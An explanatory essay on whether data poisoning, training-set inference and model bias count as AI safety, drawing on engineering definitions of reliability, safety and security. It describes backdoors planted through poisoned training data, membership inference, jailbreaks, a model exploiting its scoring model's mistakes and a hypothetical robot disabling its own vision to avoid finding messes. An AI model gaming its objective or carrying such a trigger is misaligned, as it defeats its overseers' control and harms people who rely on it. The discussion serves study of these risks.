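# Do data poisoning, training-set inference and model bias count as AI safety?

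## The three disputed problems and how they came to be called safety

AI safety is a field of research and policy that deals with harm from artificial intelligence systems, but its boundaries are unsettled. Many lists of its problems include data poisoning, training-set inference and model bias, while critics would classify all three under security, privacy or fairness instead. A hypothetical example of each shows where the disagreement comes from.

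Suppose a building opens its doors by face recognition, and someone tampered with the pictures used to train the system before it went into use. The system works correctly except that it also admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021; "ML" is machine learning) gives a similar example. An intruder might hurt the people inside, which is a reason to call this a safety problem, but someone planned the attack, and keeping intruders out is the job of security staff.

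Suppose a hospital uses the records of its patients with a certain disease to build a system that predicts how such patients will respond to a drug. An outsider sends the system questions, works out from the answers that his neighbour's record was used to build it, and so learns that his neighbour has the disease. The system did not malfunction, and every prediction may have been accurate. Whether this is a safety problem seems to depend on whether a loss of privacy is the right kind of harm.

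In the last example, a bank's credit-scoring system gives applicants of one race lower scores than other applicants with the same finances. Nobody attacked the system and nobody is injured, but people lose loans, and perhaps houses or businesses as a result. Someone who thinks of safety as protection from injury will probably call this unfair rather than unsafe, while someone who includes any serious damage to a person's life will call it both.

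### Models, training data and deployment

All three cases involve machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is a *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name. Developers collect examples, called *training data*, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers in the model, called *weights*, until its outputs fit those examples. *Deployment* means then using the finished model on real doors, patients or loan applications.

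Hendrycks and colleagues point out that short code patches cannot make a system built this way free of errors, because no programmer wrote the instructions it follows. A fault introduced through the training data is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, whether it came from an attacker, a careless clerk or a long history of prejudiced lending.

*Data poisoning* means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The tampering happens before deployment, and its effect appears afterwards. The model behind the face-recognition door has what researchers call a backdoor, meaning that it behaves correctly in almost every situation but misbehaves when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because developers now train many models on material collected from the internet with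 little checking. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a few carefully made images, sentences or pieces of code on a public website could be enough to poison a model. Developers also tend to build new models on top of a few existing ones, so a single poisoned model can pass its backdoor on to many others.

*Training-set inference* means using a trained model to work out what data its developers trained it on. Its main form, membership inference, means determining whether a given record was in the training data, as in the hospital case. A more ambitious version recovers pieces of the data itself. Unlike poisoning, which changes the model through its training data, inference leaves the model unchanged.

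*Model bias* means systematic differences in how a model treats or portrays groups of people. The credit score is an example of treatment, and a text generator that keeps casting members of one religion as criminals would be an example of portrayal. (Statisticians use "bias" differently, for an estimate that is consistently wrong in one direction.) Bias requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction. A model that accurately reproduces a bank's past decisions will also reproduce any prejudice that went into them.

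### The 2016 agenda: accidents

Two papers, five years apart, did a good deal to set the field's technical agenda, and the three problems stand differently in each.

The earlier one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world ...". They remarked in passing that in public discussions people often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", so the broad term in their title covered a fairly narrow subject.

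They sorted accidents by the point at which a designer goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster, or it switches off its own vision so that it finds no more messes.
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and it cannot ask the staff about every object.
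- The objective may be right while the learning goes wrong, for instance because the training data were too few or badly chosen. The robot experiments with a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

None of the problems on this list involves an attacker. Near the beginning, Amodei and colleagues say that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security and fairness, and then describe accidents as another class of problem. Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they ask how developers can protect privacy when they train on medical data, how they can make sure that systems do not discriminate, and what a malicious adversary can do to a system. These questions roughly correspond to training-set inference, model bias and data poisoning. They describe many of these topics as closely related to accidents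 or overlapping with them. Readers can therefore cite the heading to include the three problems in AI safety, or the introduction to exclude them.

The overlap shows in one of the paper's proposed experiments, which is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then test it on noisy and accented speech. Recognisers of the time did badly on such speech and were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues call this problem distributional shift, their term for a model receiving inputs unlike those in its training data. A fairness researcher would call the same result bias against people with an accent.

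Poisoning is hard to classify under the paper's account of accidents. The poisoned door does not count as an accident, because the paper requires the behaviour to come from poor design and has a separate entry for security. But at one point the paper describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Read literally, that description fits the door, because its designer did not expect the jewellery to work.

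Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, later matched each of three problems from the 2016 paper with a real deployment that fitted its description, looking for difficulties that the existing frameworks did not adequately address. Their complaint is therefore about whether sorting failures by steps in the technical design is enough to understand them, rather than about what the 2016 list left out.

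### The 2021 agenda: attackers come in

Hendrycks and colleagues described their paper as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, written with five years of hindsight. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the earlier paper. The new definition, which did not mention accidents, described ML safety as research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events.

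The paper divides the field into four parts. Robustness is the ability to withstand unusual events and attacks. Monitoring is the detection of hazards, including hidden ones. Alignment is building models that represent and pursue human values. Systemic safety covers the environment in which people run the models, including cyberattacks. Several of these parts cover attackers, and monitoring explicitly includes data poisoning as one way of planting a backdoor. The suggested work includes tools that detect backdoors or poisoned data, methods for cleaning a model that has a backdoor, and contests in which some researchers plant backdoors and others try to find them.

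Hendrycks and colleagues include attackers partly because attacks can cause harm. They also give a more technical reason, which makes the change look less like mere expansion. Developers often train one model to score the behaviour of another, because nobody can write down exactly what good behaviour is. The scored model is then trained to get high scores, which it can do by exploiting the scoring model's mistakes. This resembles an attack, although no human attacker is present. If the comparison holds, research on resisting attackers is also research on the 2016 problem of the robot that games its objective. Hendrycks and colleagues add, more tentatively, that systems which withstand the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with rare bad luck.

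This argument supports studying adversaries in general, but it applies less directly to the poisoned door, where a human attacker introduced the fault through the data. For backdoors, the paper relies mainly on the simpler point that a model with a hidden trigger may do something destructive that its operators could not have foreseen.

Of the other two problems, the 2021 agenda partly covers model bias and leaves out training-set inference. The paper lists privacy and fairness among related areas and strongly supports research on them, but sets them aside "for purposes of scope". Fairness then reappears under alignment, as one of the values that a model might learn to represent.

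Training-set inference came to be called safety at least partly because people made lists of the harms AI systems cause. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes several such lists. In the one by Weidinger and colleagues, "representational harms" include biases inside models and unequal behaviour towards social groups, and "privacy harms" occur when users can extract sensitive information from a system's training data. If AI safety is about harm from AI systems, and the harms include those two, then the bank and hospital cases both count as safety problems, whether or not they resemble an accident or a rogue robot.

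### What current definitions cover

Current definitions of AI safety reflect this history. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) define it as research that aims "to identify causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and to develop tools that make the systems work "safely and reliably". The paper is part of a series of introductions to the subject published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

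Whether these cases fit the definition depends on the word "unintended", and the definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. If the designer's do, the poisoned door qualifies. CSET seems to read it that way, since the series includes a brief on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model. The biased credit score qualifies only if the bank did not want the bias, which is an odd result. The hospital model fits worst, because it gives the predictions its designers wanted and the leak lies in what an outsider can conclude from them. One could call the leak itself unintended behaviour, but that stretches the phrase.

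The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, worked with CSET's analysts on a related definition strict enough to sort papers by. It covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" once deployed. Where the intention is unstated, the person sorting papers assumes that designers do not want outcomes a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race. Undesired bias is on the list of topics that count. Poisoning is not listed by name, though adversarial inputs and corrupted input data are. Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning does not count.

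The privacy exclusion is debatable on the definition's own terms. It appears as a note to a rule about producing data and other inputs responsibly, which is a reasonable place for questions such as whether patients consented. But the hospital's leak happens after deployment, through the model's answers, and looks a lot like an adverse side effect.

CSET staff labelled articles using the definition, and ETO used those labels to help build a classifier that picked out safety papers from a large body of English-language AI research. ETO's counts of safety research therefore depend on where the staff drew the line, so ETO asks readers to treat them as estimates.

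Wikipedia's definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, is the widest of the three. It describes a field focused on "preventing accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" of AI systems. It sets no condition about intention, so it clearly covers the door and the bank. It also covers the hospital if loss of privacy is a harm, and few people would deny that it can be.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini present the 2016 definition, CSET's and Wikipedia's as expressing roughly the same idea, that AI safety is about reducing harm from AI. That seems a fair summary of the definitions' general spirit, but it omits the word that matters most for the three disputed problems, "unintended", which appears in the first two definitions but not in the third.

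### Three questions in one dispute

When people argue over whether the door, the hospital or the bank is a safety problem, they are often answering different questions.

One question is what "safety" means. Evidence about usage is relevant, including usage among engineers, who gave safety, security and reliability separate meanings long before machine learning. But this evidence can support two different answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the concept that guides their decisions. For example, a researcher may agree that AI safety covers all harm from AI and still treat a paper on loan discrimination as belonging to another field.

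What a research field should contain is a separate question, and a dictionary is little help with it. A field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments call as experts. Shared methods may be a good reason to group two problems, though limited time may justify keeping them separate. The phrase "for purposes of scope" in the 2021 paper addresses only this question. It reflects a choice about what the paper would cover, and it would be a mistake to cite the paper as showing that privacy is not a matter of safety.

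People can also disagree about who should be responsible for a fix. For the poisoned door, it could be whoever compiled the pictures, the company that trained the model or the owner of the building, among others. Confusion about what "safety" means can leave such a case unregulated. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes security. Policymakers who usually separate the two then write rules that leave out attackers. Those rules would not cover the door, even though both groups used the word correctly by their own definitions.

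The answers can also differ within a single case. A lawyer for the hospital might think "safety" is the wrong word for the leak and want privacy specialists rather than safety researchers to study such leaks. She could still insist that the team that built the model repair it, since that team is the one that can retrain it or limit what outsiders may ask.

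## Reliability and safety in engineering

In engineering, a reliable system keeps doing its job and a safe system does no unacceptable damage. The two properties often go together, because a machine that keeps breaking down has more chances to hurt someone. But a system can have either one without the other, so a reliability problem in an AI system may or may not also be a safety problem.

### From fault to failure

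In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to record the minimum on which computing specialists agree. They describe how systems go wrong as a chain. A *fault* is whatever people judge to have caused an error. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is an event in which the system's service departs from what its designers intended.

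An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. If its programmer types a wrong conversion factor for one drug, that is a fault. The fault lies dormant until a nurse selects that drug, and then the pump calculates a wrong rate and stores it. The stored rate is an error. The pump fails when it delivers the drug at that rate.

Many errors never cause a failure. A second calculation inside the pump may catch the wrong rate, or the nurse may enter a new prescription before the drip starts. The chain can also continue beyond the pump, because the failure of one part acts as a fault in any larger system that depends on it. The manufacturer would say the pump has failed, but for the hospital this is a fault, which staff may still catch before the patient is injured.

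Within this scheme, reliability is "continuity of correct service" and safety is "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". Avižienis and colleagues treat both as parts of *dependability*, a system's ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than people can accept. Roughly speaking, reliability concerns how often a system fails and safety concerns how bad the results are. (The scheme also covers confidentiality and faults that someone introduces maliciously, which belong with security.)

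Here, a failure is catastrophic if the harm it does is vastly greater than the benefit of the working service, and minor if the two are similar in size. A single patient's death would make the pump's failure catastrophic in this sense, but people who argue about catastrophic risks from AI don't have such failures in mind.

### Counting failures and counting injuries

Engineers usually express reliability as a probability, R(t), which is the chance that a system runs for a time t without failing. The simplest case is a system that fails at a constant average rate λ, however old it is. Its chance of surviving then shrinks by the same proportion in every hour, which gives

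R(t) = exp(−λt).

Suppose the pump fails on average once in 1,000 hours, so that λ is 0.001 per hour. Its chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure is exp(−1), or only about 37%. Suppose also that in 99 failures out of 100, the pump stops and sounds an alarm, and a nurse restarts it. The remaining failure injures a patient. Injuries then occur at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, and the chance of running for 1,000 hours without one is exp(−0.01), or about 99%.

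The two measures can rank products in opposite orders, so a hospital that compared only failure rates could buy the more dangerous pump. A rival pump fails half as often, but one in ten of its failures injures the patient, so it injures patients five times as often. It is more likely to run for 1,000 hours without failing (about 61%) but less likely to run that long without injuring anyone (about 95%).

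The formula suits parts that break at random, but software faults mostly aren't random. The wrong conversion factor produces the same wrong dose every time, so the failure rate λ depends on how often nurses choose that drug. If the hospital moves the pump to a ward that uses the drug daily, λ goes up even though the pump hasn't changed.

### Accidents in which every part works

Every injury described so far has come from a failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a growing number of accidents happen without one. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Under these definitions, a part can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident, because the requirements may be wrong.

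*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The computer's programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, it should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it followed its specification exactly, sounding the alarm and leaving the controls alone. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

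More dependable parts would not have helped, and extending the pump example shows that the problem is general. Suppose that once in 10,000 hours a nurse enters ten times the intended dose, and the pump correctly delivers it. Counting injuries from both these errors and the original pump's failures, the chance of 1,000 hours without an injury is about 89.6%. Eliminating every pump failure would raise it only to 90.5%. A pump that asked for confirmation of unusually large doses would prevent far more injuries, but somebody would first have to notice that the specification needed this check.

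In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Engineers expected the landing legs to generate brief false touchdown signals when they unfolded during the descent, but the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, this happened at a height of 40 metres, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as specified, and that the designers had not considered every way the two could interact.

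This case is less clear than the reactor. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct what happened. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the laboratory that managed the mission, calls the early shutdown the probable cause and expresses little doubt about it. But it also concludes that the software "did not behave in the manner intended", which sounds like a failure. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software was required to ignore the false signals, but the requirement did not describe them, and the programmers did not properly account for them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans called for a check that the system could withstand such signals.

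Whether the software failed therefore depends on what one compares it with. Avižienis and colleagues compare a system with its intended function rather than its written specification. On their view, a system can meet its specification and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a failure has occurred. They would call the crash a failure of the lander. Leveson could agree, since her claim is about the components.

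Her practical advice holds up under either description. Sturdier legs or a spare computer running the same program would not have saved the lander. According to JPL, engineers had listed a false touchdown signal among the ways the mission could be lost before the lander reached Mars, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing convinced them that there was nothing to worry about. They had found the hazard by starting from the accident they feared, then dismissed it because of assurances about a component.

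### Four combinations

The table shows the four combinations of whether a system met its specification and whether it did harm. "Harm" here means injury to people or damage to property or the environment.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Met the specification** | The pump delivers the right dose. | The reactor's computer leaves the controls alone, and chemicals escape. |
| **Missed the specification** | A plant shuts down because of a false alarm. | The pump miscalculates and delivers an overdose. |

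Reliability engineers try to keep systems out of the lower row, while safety engineers try to keep them out of the right-hand column. The overdose concerns both groups, which helps explain why people confuse the two jobs.

A system that raises false alarms can be safe without being reliable. If a controller shuts down a chemical plant twice a week because a sensor reading looks slightly odd, the plant is a commercial failure, but it may be very safe. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if its failures leave it in a safe state. Leveson points out that human operators can also be unreliable and safe, for instance when they ignore a prescribed procedure that would have caused an accident.

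Engineers sometimes have to give up some reliability to get more safety, or the reverse. In Leveson's example, strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. The doors of an automated train must stay closed unless the train is stopped at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency.

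Reliability and safety are clearly separate for the specifications engineers usually write, which list particular behaviours. They are much less separate if "specification" means everything a sensible person would have wanted. If every specification included "do no harm", every harmful act would be a failure, so a perfectly reliable system would have to be safe. But nobody can test a reactor's computer against "do no harm" until a safety analysis has worked out specific dangers, such as that an oil warning might arrive just after the catalyst. Even then, some failures, such as false alarms, would hurt nobody.

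### Which harms count, and where

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses the dominant industry definition of safety as a baseline for judging how far AI researchers have widened the word. On this definition, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mainly means bodily injury and severe psychological injury. Fearnley and Habli report that IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, both use a definition of this kind.

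*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest measure multiplies the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000. Since engineers can rarely eliminate risk, they must decide how much is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli stress that no universal standard exists and that the decision involves value judgements that differ between industries. Safety is therefore not a purely technical matter, even under the traditional definition.

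Risk also depends on where and how people use a system. Leveson notes that a nuclear power station can shut itself down when something goes wrong, but an aircraft in flight can't always do so. She also describes an underground silo for American nuclear missiles, where the designers of the lift had thought only about raising a fuelled missile to fire it. The lift may have been adequate for that job, but during a test the crew had to bring a fuelled missile back down. The lift held until the last five feet and then dropped the missile, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100.

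For this reason Leveson calls safety an *emergent* property, which arises from the parts working together in their surroundings and which no part has by itself. The same must hold for a machine-learning model. A face-recognition model becomes safe or unsafe only when someone connects it to a door, a camera or a photo album.

Engineers disagree, however, about which harms safety covers. Leveson's account covers losses in general, and *Engineering a Safer World* explicitly includes losses of money, information and the mission itself. In her own example, the crash on Mars injured nobody but counts as an accident because NASA lost a spacecraft and its mission. A critic who wants to keep privacy out of AI safety can cite the traditional list of harms, but cannot claim that all safety engineers use it. The wider list also makes safety harder to separate from reliability. If losing the mission is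 a safety matter, then a plant that shuts down twice a week and goes bankrupt starts to look unsafe, and the distinction depends mostly on which losses count as "unacceptable".

### Harm above a threshold

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and *epistemic uncertainty*, which is ignorance about how likely those outcomes are. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, whatever kind of damage it does. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) restates the definition and requires developers to address both risk and uncertainty, either in what the algorithm optimises or through measures outside it.

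This is more demanding than ordinary machine learning, in which developers minimise the average error on the training data. For m examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the training procedure looks for a model h that makes

(1/m) Σ L(h(x), y)

as small as possible, where L measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Varshney gives several reasons why success at this does not amount to safety. L usually measures a numerical discrepancy rather than anyone's suffering. The training data may come from a different population than the one the model will meet, or contain no examples at all of some rare cases. And an average over thousands of patients is little comfort when a doctor will use the model on only a few.

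Varshney uses the threshold to sort applications into two types. Safety matters in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing because they can profoundly affect people's lives. Choosing how to compress a video stream or which story to put at the top of a news site has small consequences, so developers can concentrate on average performance. Loan approval would not obviously qualify under the traditional list, since refusing a loan causes no physical injury or property damage. It qualifies under Varshney's threshold because that depends on how severe the harm is, rather than what kind it is.

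News selection shows a weakness in that limit. If the threshold applies to each outcome separately, a million harms just below it count for nothing, even against a single harm just above it. Yet misleading a million readers slightly might well be worse than misleading one reader badly. Varshney could add up the costs before applying the threshold, but then large-scale systems would no longer fall so easily into the harmless group. The definition also doesn't specify who sets the threshold, only that the cost must be high enough "in some human sense".

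Varshney's version of the fail-safe plant is the *reject option*, in which a model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Developers commonly use it when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney warns that this works badly for rare cases, because the position of the boundary is largely arbitrary where the training data contains no examples. A case can therefore lie far from the boundary and still get quite a wrong answer. He recommends that a person always examine such cases. The model would be less useful because it would answer less often, but it would probably be safer.

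### Models without a specification

The face-recognition door has a fairly clear specification, which is to open for staff and stay shut for everyone else. The bank's credit score has one too, although a biased score may satisfy it. A general-purpose model that can draft a contract, discuss a rash or write a poem has no comparable specification. Fearnley and Habli contrast such models with nuclear power, where engineers built safety procedures around well-understood processes and clear thresholds for failure.

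*Engineering a Safer World* points out that if there are no requirements "either specified or assumed", there can be no failure. A general-purpose model with no requirements could therefore never be unreliable, which makes it awkward to classify its mistakes as reliability problems. In practice, people do assume requirements for such models, and there are several places to look for them.

The most exact candidate for a model's specification is its training objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, but a model may do well at that by repeating a common medical mistake. A developer's published rules of conduct are closer to what people care about, though a tester can't use a rule such as "be helpful" to judge whether a particular answer about a rash is right. One could also treat each user's request as a specification. This works well when a user asks for a translation of a letter,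 but badly when a user asks how to make a poison, because a correct answer may be harmful.

A company that builds a product on the model can write a more conventional specification. It might require a medical helpline, for example, to state doses correctly and refer emergencies to a doctor. Testers can then count failures and estimate λ. That estimate applies to the helpline, but it would mean little for a novelist who uses the same model and wants a character to give bad medical advice. A general-purpose model can therefore be called reliable only with respect to a task, a set of conditions and somebody's standard of correctness. A critic who calls a problem "just reliability" without specifying these has not said what the model failed to do.

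Safety depends less on a specification than reliability does. Someone who is poisoned by following a model's advice has been injured, whatever the developer wanted the model to do. Estimating the chance of injury beforehand is difficult because an engineer needs to know who will use the model and for what, and nobody fully knows this for a general-purpose model. In Varshney's terms, much of the problem is epistemic uncertainty rather than risk, and a low rate of injuries in last year's uses may be weak evidence about next year's.

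## Security and the role of an attacker

Security is the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, usually against someone who is trying to damage them. Some writers call a problem a security problem whenever a system loses one of these three properties, and others only when there is an attacker. The difference matters little for the poisoned door, which involves both a damaged system and an attacker, but it matters a good deal for leaks and misuse.

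### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Avižienis and colleagues define confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system, and availability as readiness for correct service. For security, they count an alteration as improper if it is unauthorised, and they require the system to be ready only for authorised actions. The hospital's model loses confidentiality if an outsider learns whose records it was built from. The bank's model loses integrity if a clerk secretly changes its weights to favour his friends. Either model loses availability if someone floods it with so many requests that nobody else can use it.

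Qi and colleagues list users' conversations and the *system prompt*, as well as training data, among the things an AI system should keep confidential. The system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. They divide integrity into data integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the data without authorisation, and system integrity, meaning that the system performs its intended function without unauthorised manipulation. Whoever tampered with the door's training pictures damaged the integrity of the data and, once the developers had trained on it, of the system.

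These properties alone don't separate security from reliability. A power cut makes the hospital's model unavailable, as a flood of requests does, and Avižienis and colleagues count integrity and availability as parts of dependability too. In their scheme, only confidentiality is specific to security. They describe how the two fields moved closer together as dependability specialists realised that they had ignored malicious faults and security specialists realised that they had concentrated too much on confidentiality. According to Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security by the same three properties but allows for others, including reliability. Drawing a clear line between security and reliability therefore requires looking at the attacker.

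### Malicious faults

Avižienis and colleagues, who trace system failures back to faults, call a fault malicious if a person introduced it to harm the system during its use. Such a person wants to halt or disrupt the service, access confidential information or improperly modify the system. These goals correspond to the security properties of availability, confidentiality and integrity, respectively.

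Some malicious faults are harmful logic inside the system, such as viruses, or "logic bombs" that a dishonest developer plants before the system goes into use. Others are intrusion attempts, which come from outside while the system is running. The backdoor in the door's model is a kind of logic bomb that lies dormant until someone puts on the jewellery, although it consists of learned weights rather than code. The outsider's questions to the hospital's model are closer to an intrusion attempt, but an unusual one, because he may never go beyond the access that the hospital gave him.

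An attack from outside normally needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the attack do damage. The vulnerability is typically an honest mistake, such as a programmer failing to check the length of an input. A break-in can therefore have both a careless programmer and a malicious intruder among its causes, and the company could have prevented it by dealing with either.

Faults can also be deliberate without being malicious. An operator may knowingly break a procedure to get through an unexpected situation, without realising the damage it will do. Avižienis and colleagues note that people usually call such bad decisions accidental, but prefer to distinguish those that come from incompetence.

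### The test by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose to divide the two fields by whether anyone meant to cause the problem. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

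They explain the difference with two ways of protecting a message. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a *checksum*, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. If noise has changed the message, his number will probably differ from hers, and he asks her to send it again. But the method is public, so if Eve intercepts and rewrites the message, she can calculate a matching checksum and Bob won't notice the change. To prevent this, Alice needs a *message authentication code*, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but she can't calculate the matching code without the key.

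For example, a toy checksum could be the last digit of the sum of the message's digits, so that the payment order "250" gets the checksum 7. If noise turns the order into "258", Bob calculates 5 instead of 7 and rejects it. If Eve changes the order to "950", she also changes the checksum to 4, and Bob pays. When noise scrambles a message completely, this checksum misses the change about one time in ten. A longer checksum could make that chance tiny, but Eve would still succeed every time because she can calculate the right checksum for her altered message.

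Lin and colleagues conclude that safety and security need different tools, and that people who use one name for both may pick the wrong tool. They class data poisoning and membership inference as security problems because both are attacks. They class bias as a safety problem. In one of their examples, a medical system is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its built-in biases. A critic could use this distinction to exclude poisoning and inference from AI safety, but to exclude bias as well, the critic would need a further argument that unfairness is the wrong kind of harm.

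The test follows tradition. Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering has usually left out malevolent behaviour. Qi and colleagues describe the same split in negotiations and treaties on nuclear power, where "safety" meant preventing accidents and "security" meant stopping malicious people. But Paul also thinks that attacks such as Stuxnet, the malicious software that hit Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, changed this, and that industrial standards bodies were revising their safety standards to deal with computer attacks. An appeal to engineering tradition is therefore weaker than it would have been thirty years ago.

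### The test by direction of harm

The other way to divide the fields is by the direction of harm. Safety then concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. Zhao credits a short version of this test to Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, and adds that it shows the difference well but isn't a complete definition. In Qi and colleagues' version, the harm to the system comes from "malicious external actors", so it partly includes the test by intent.

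On this test, the poisoned door is first a security problem, because tampering with the pictures damages the system, and then a safety problem, because the door lets in an intruder who hurts someone. Qi and colleagues describe this sequence in general terms and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Netkachova and Bloomfield use the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe" for the same idea in *Security Informed Safety*.

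Zhao warns against taking the slogan to mean that safety and security are the same, and gives the example of a self-driving car. Its makers argue that the car is safe because they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. The safety argument fails because of a security problem. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both properties, and Zhao fears that reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" will ask whether the list of hazards was complete and forget to ask how the makers protect their updates.

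The test also allows for a security failure that hurts nobody. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to ignore the restrictions its developer trained into it. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-building instructions a jailbroken model gives are too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues reply that the system's restrictions are supposed to hold, so breaking one is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. Studying such failures now also prepares developers for models whose instructions would work. That seems a good reason to do the research, although it doesn't show that today's jailbreaks are dangerous.

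Burns, McDermid and Dobson proposed an earlier, related test in *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992). They call a system safety-critical if its failure could harm people directly, and security-critical if its failure could help somebody else to harm them. Like the test by intent, their definition of security-critical involves an attacker, but the attacker might not become involved until after the system has failed.

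### Crossing the two tests

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security" and tried to identify the implicit differences between the two words. Their framework separates the words using two distinctions, "system versus environment" and "malicious versus accidental", which give SEMA its name. They used it to compare how people define safety and security in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors.

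Crossing the tests gives a grid with four cells:

| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody means harm** | An infusion pump miscalculates a dose and injures a patient. | A power surge corrupts a model's weights. |
| **Somebody means harm** | A fraudster uses a working text generator to write scam letters. | An attacker poisons the pictures used to train a door. |

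The two tests give the same answers for the pump and the poisoned pictures. Under either test, an accident in which a system injures someone is a safety problem, and a deliberate attack on a system is a security problem. Because these examples come to mind first, people can work together for years without noticing that they use different tests.

The power surge is a safety matter if we classify by intent, at least when the corrupted model goes on to hurt someone. Classifying strictly by direction makes it a security matter, which sounds wrong because people don't treat a surge as a security incident. Qi and colleagues avoid this result by requiring a malicious actor. Most engineers would simply call the surge a reliability problem.

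A fraudster who uses an AI system means to do harm, which points towards security when the case is judged by intent. But nobody has damaged the system, and the harm goes outwards from it, so the case is a safety problem when judged by the direction of harm.

The biased credit score can go in either of the left-hand cells. It belongs with the pump if the bank never wanted the bias, and with the scam letters if it did. In the second case, anyone who sorts strictly by intent would have to call the score a security problem. That is hard to accept, because the wrongdoer owns the system and the security staff have nobody to keep out. Lin and colleagues could avoid this conclusion by pointing out that their definition of security requires an attack on the system. But then neither of their definitions covers deliberate discrimination, because it is neither an attack on the system nor an unintended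 harm.

### Averages and worst cases

Distinguishing accidents from attacks matters mainly because it changes how people should estimate danger. If nobody is trying to cause a failure, past failure rates are a fair guide to future ones. But an attacker looks for an input that causes the failure and then uses it again. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that might occur by accident once in a million times but that an attacker who controls the trigger could exploit every time.

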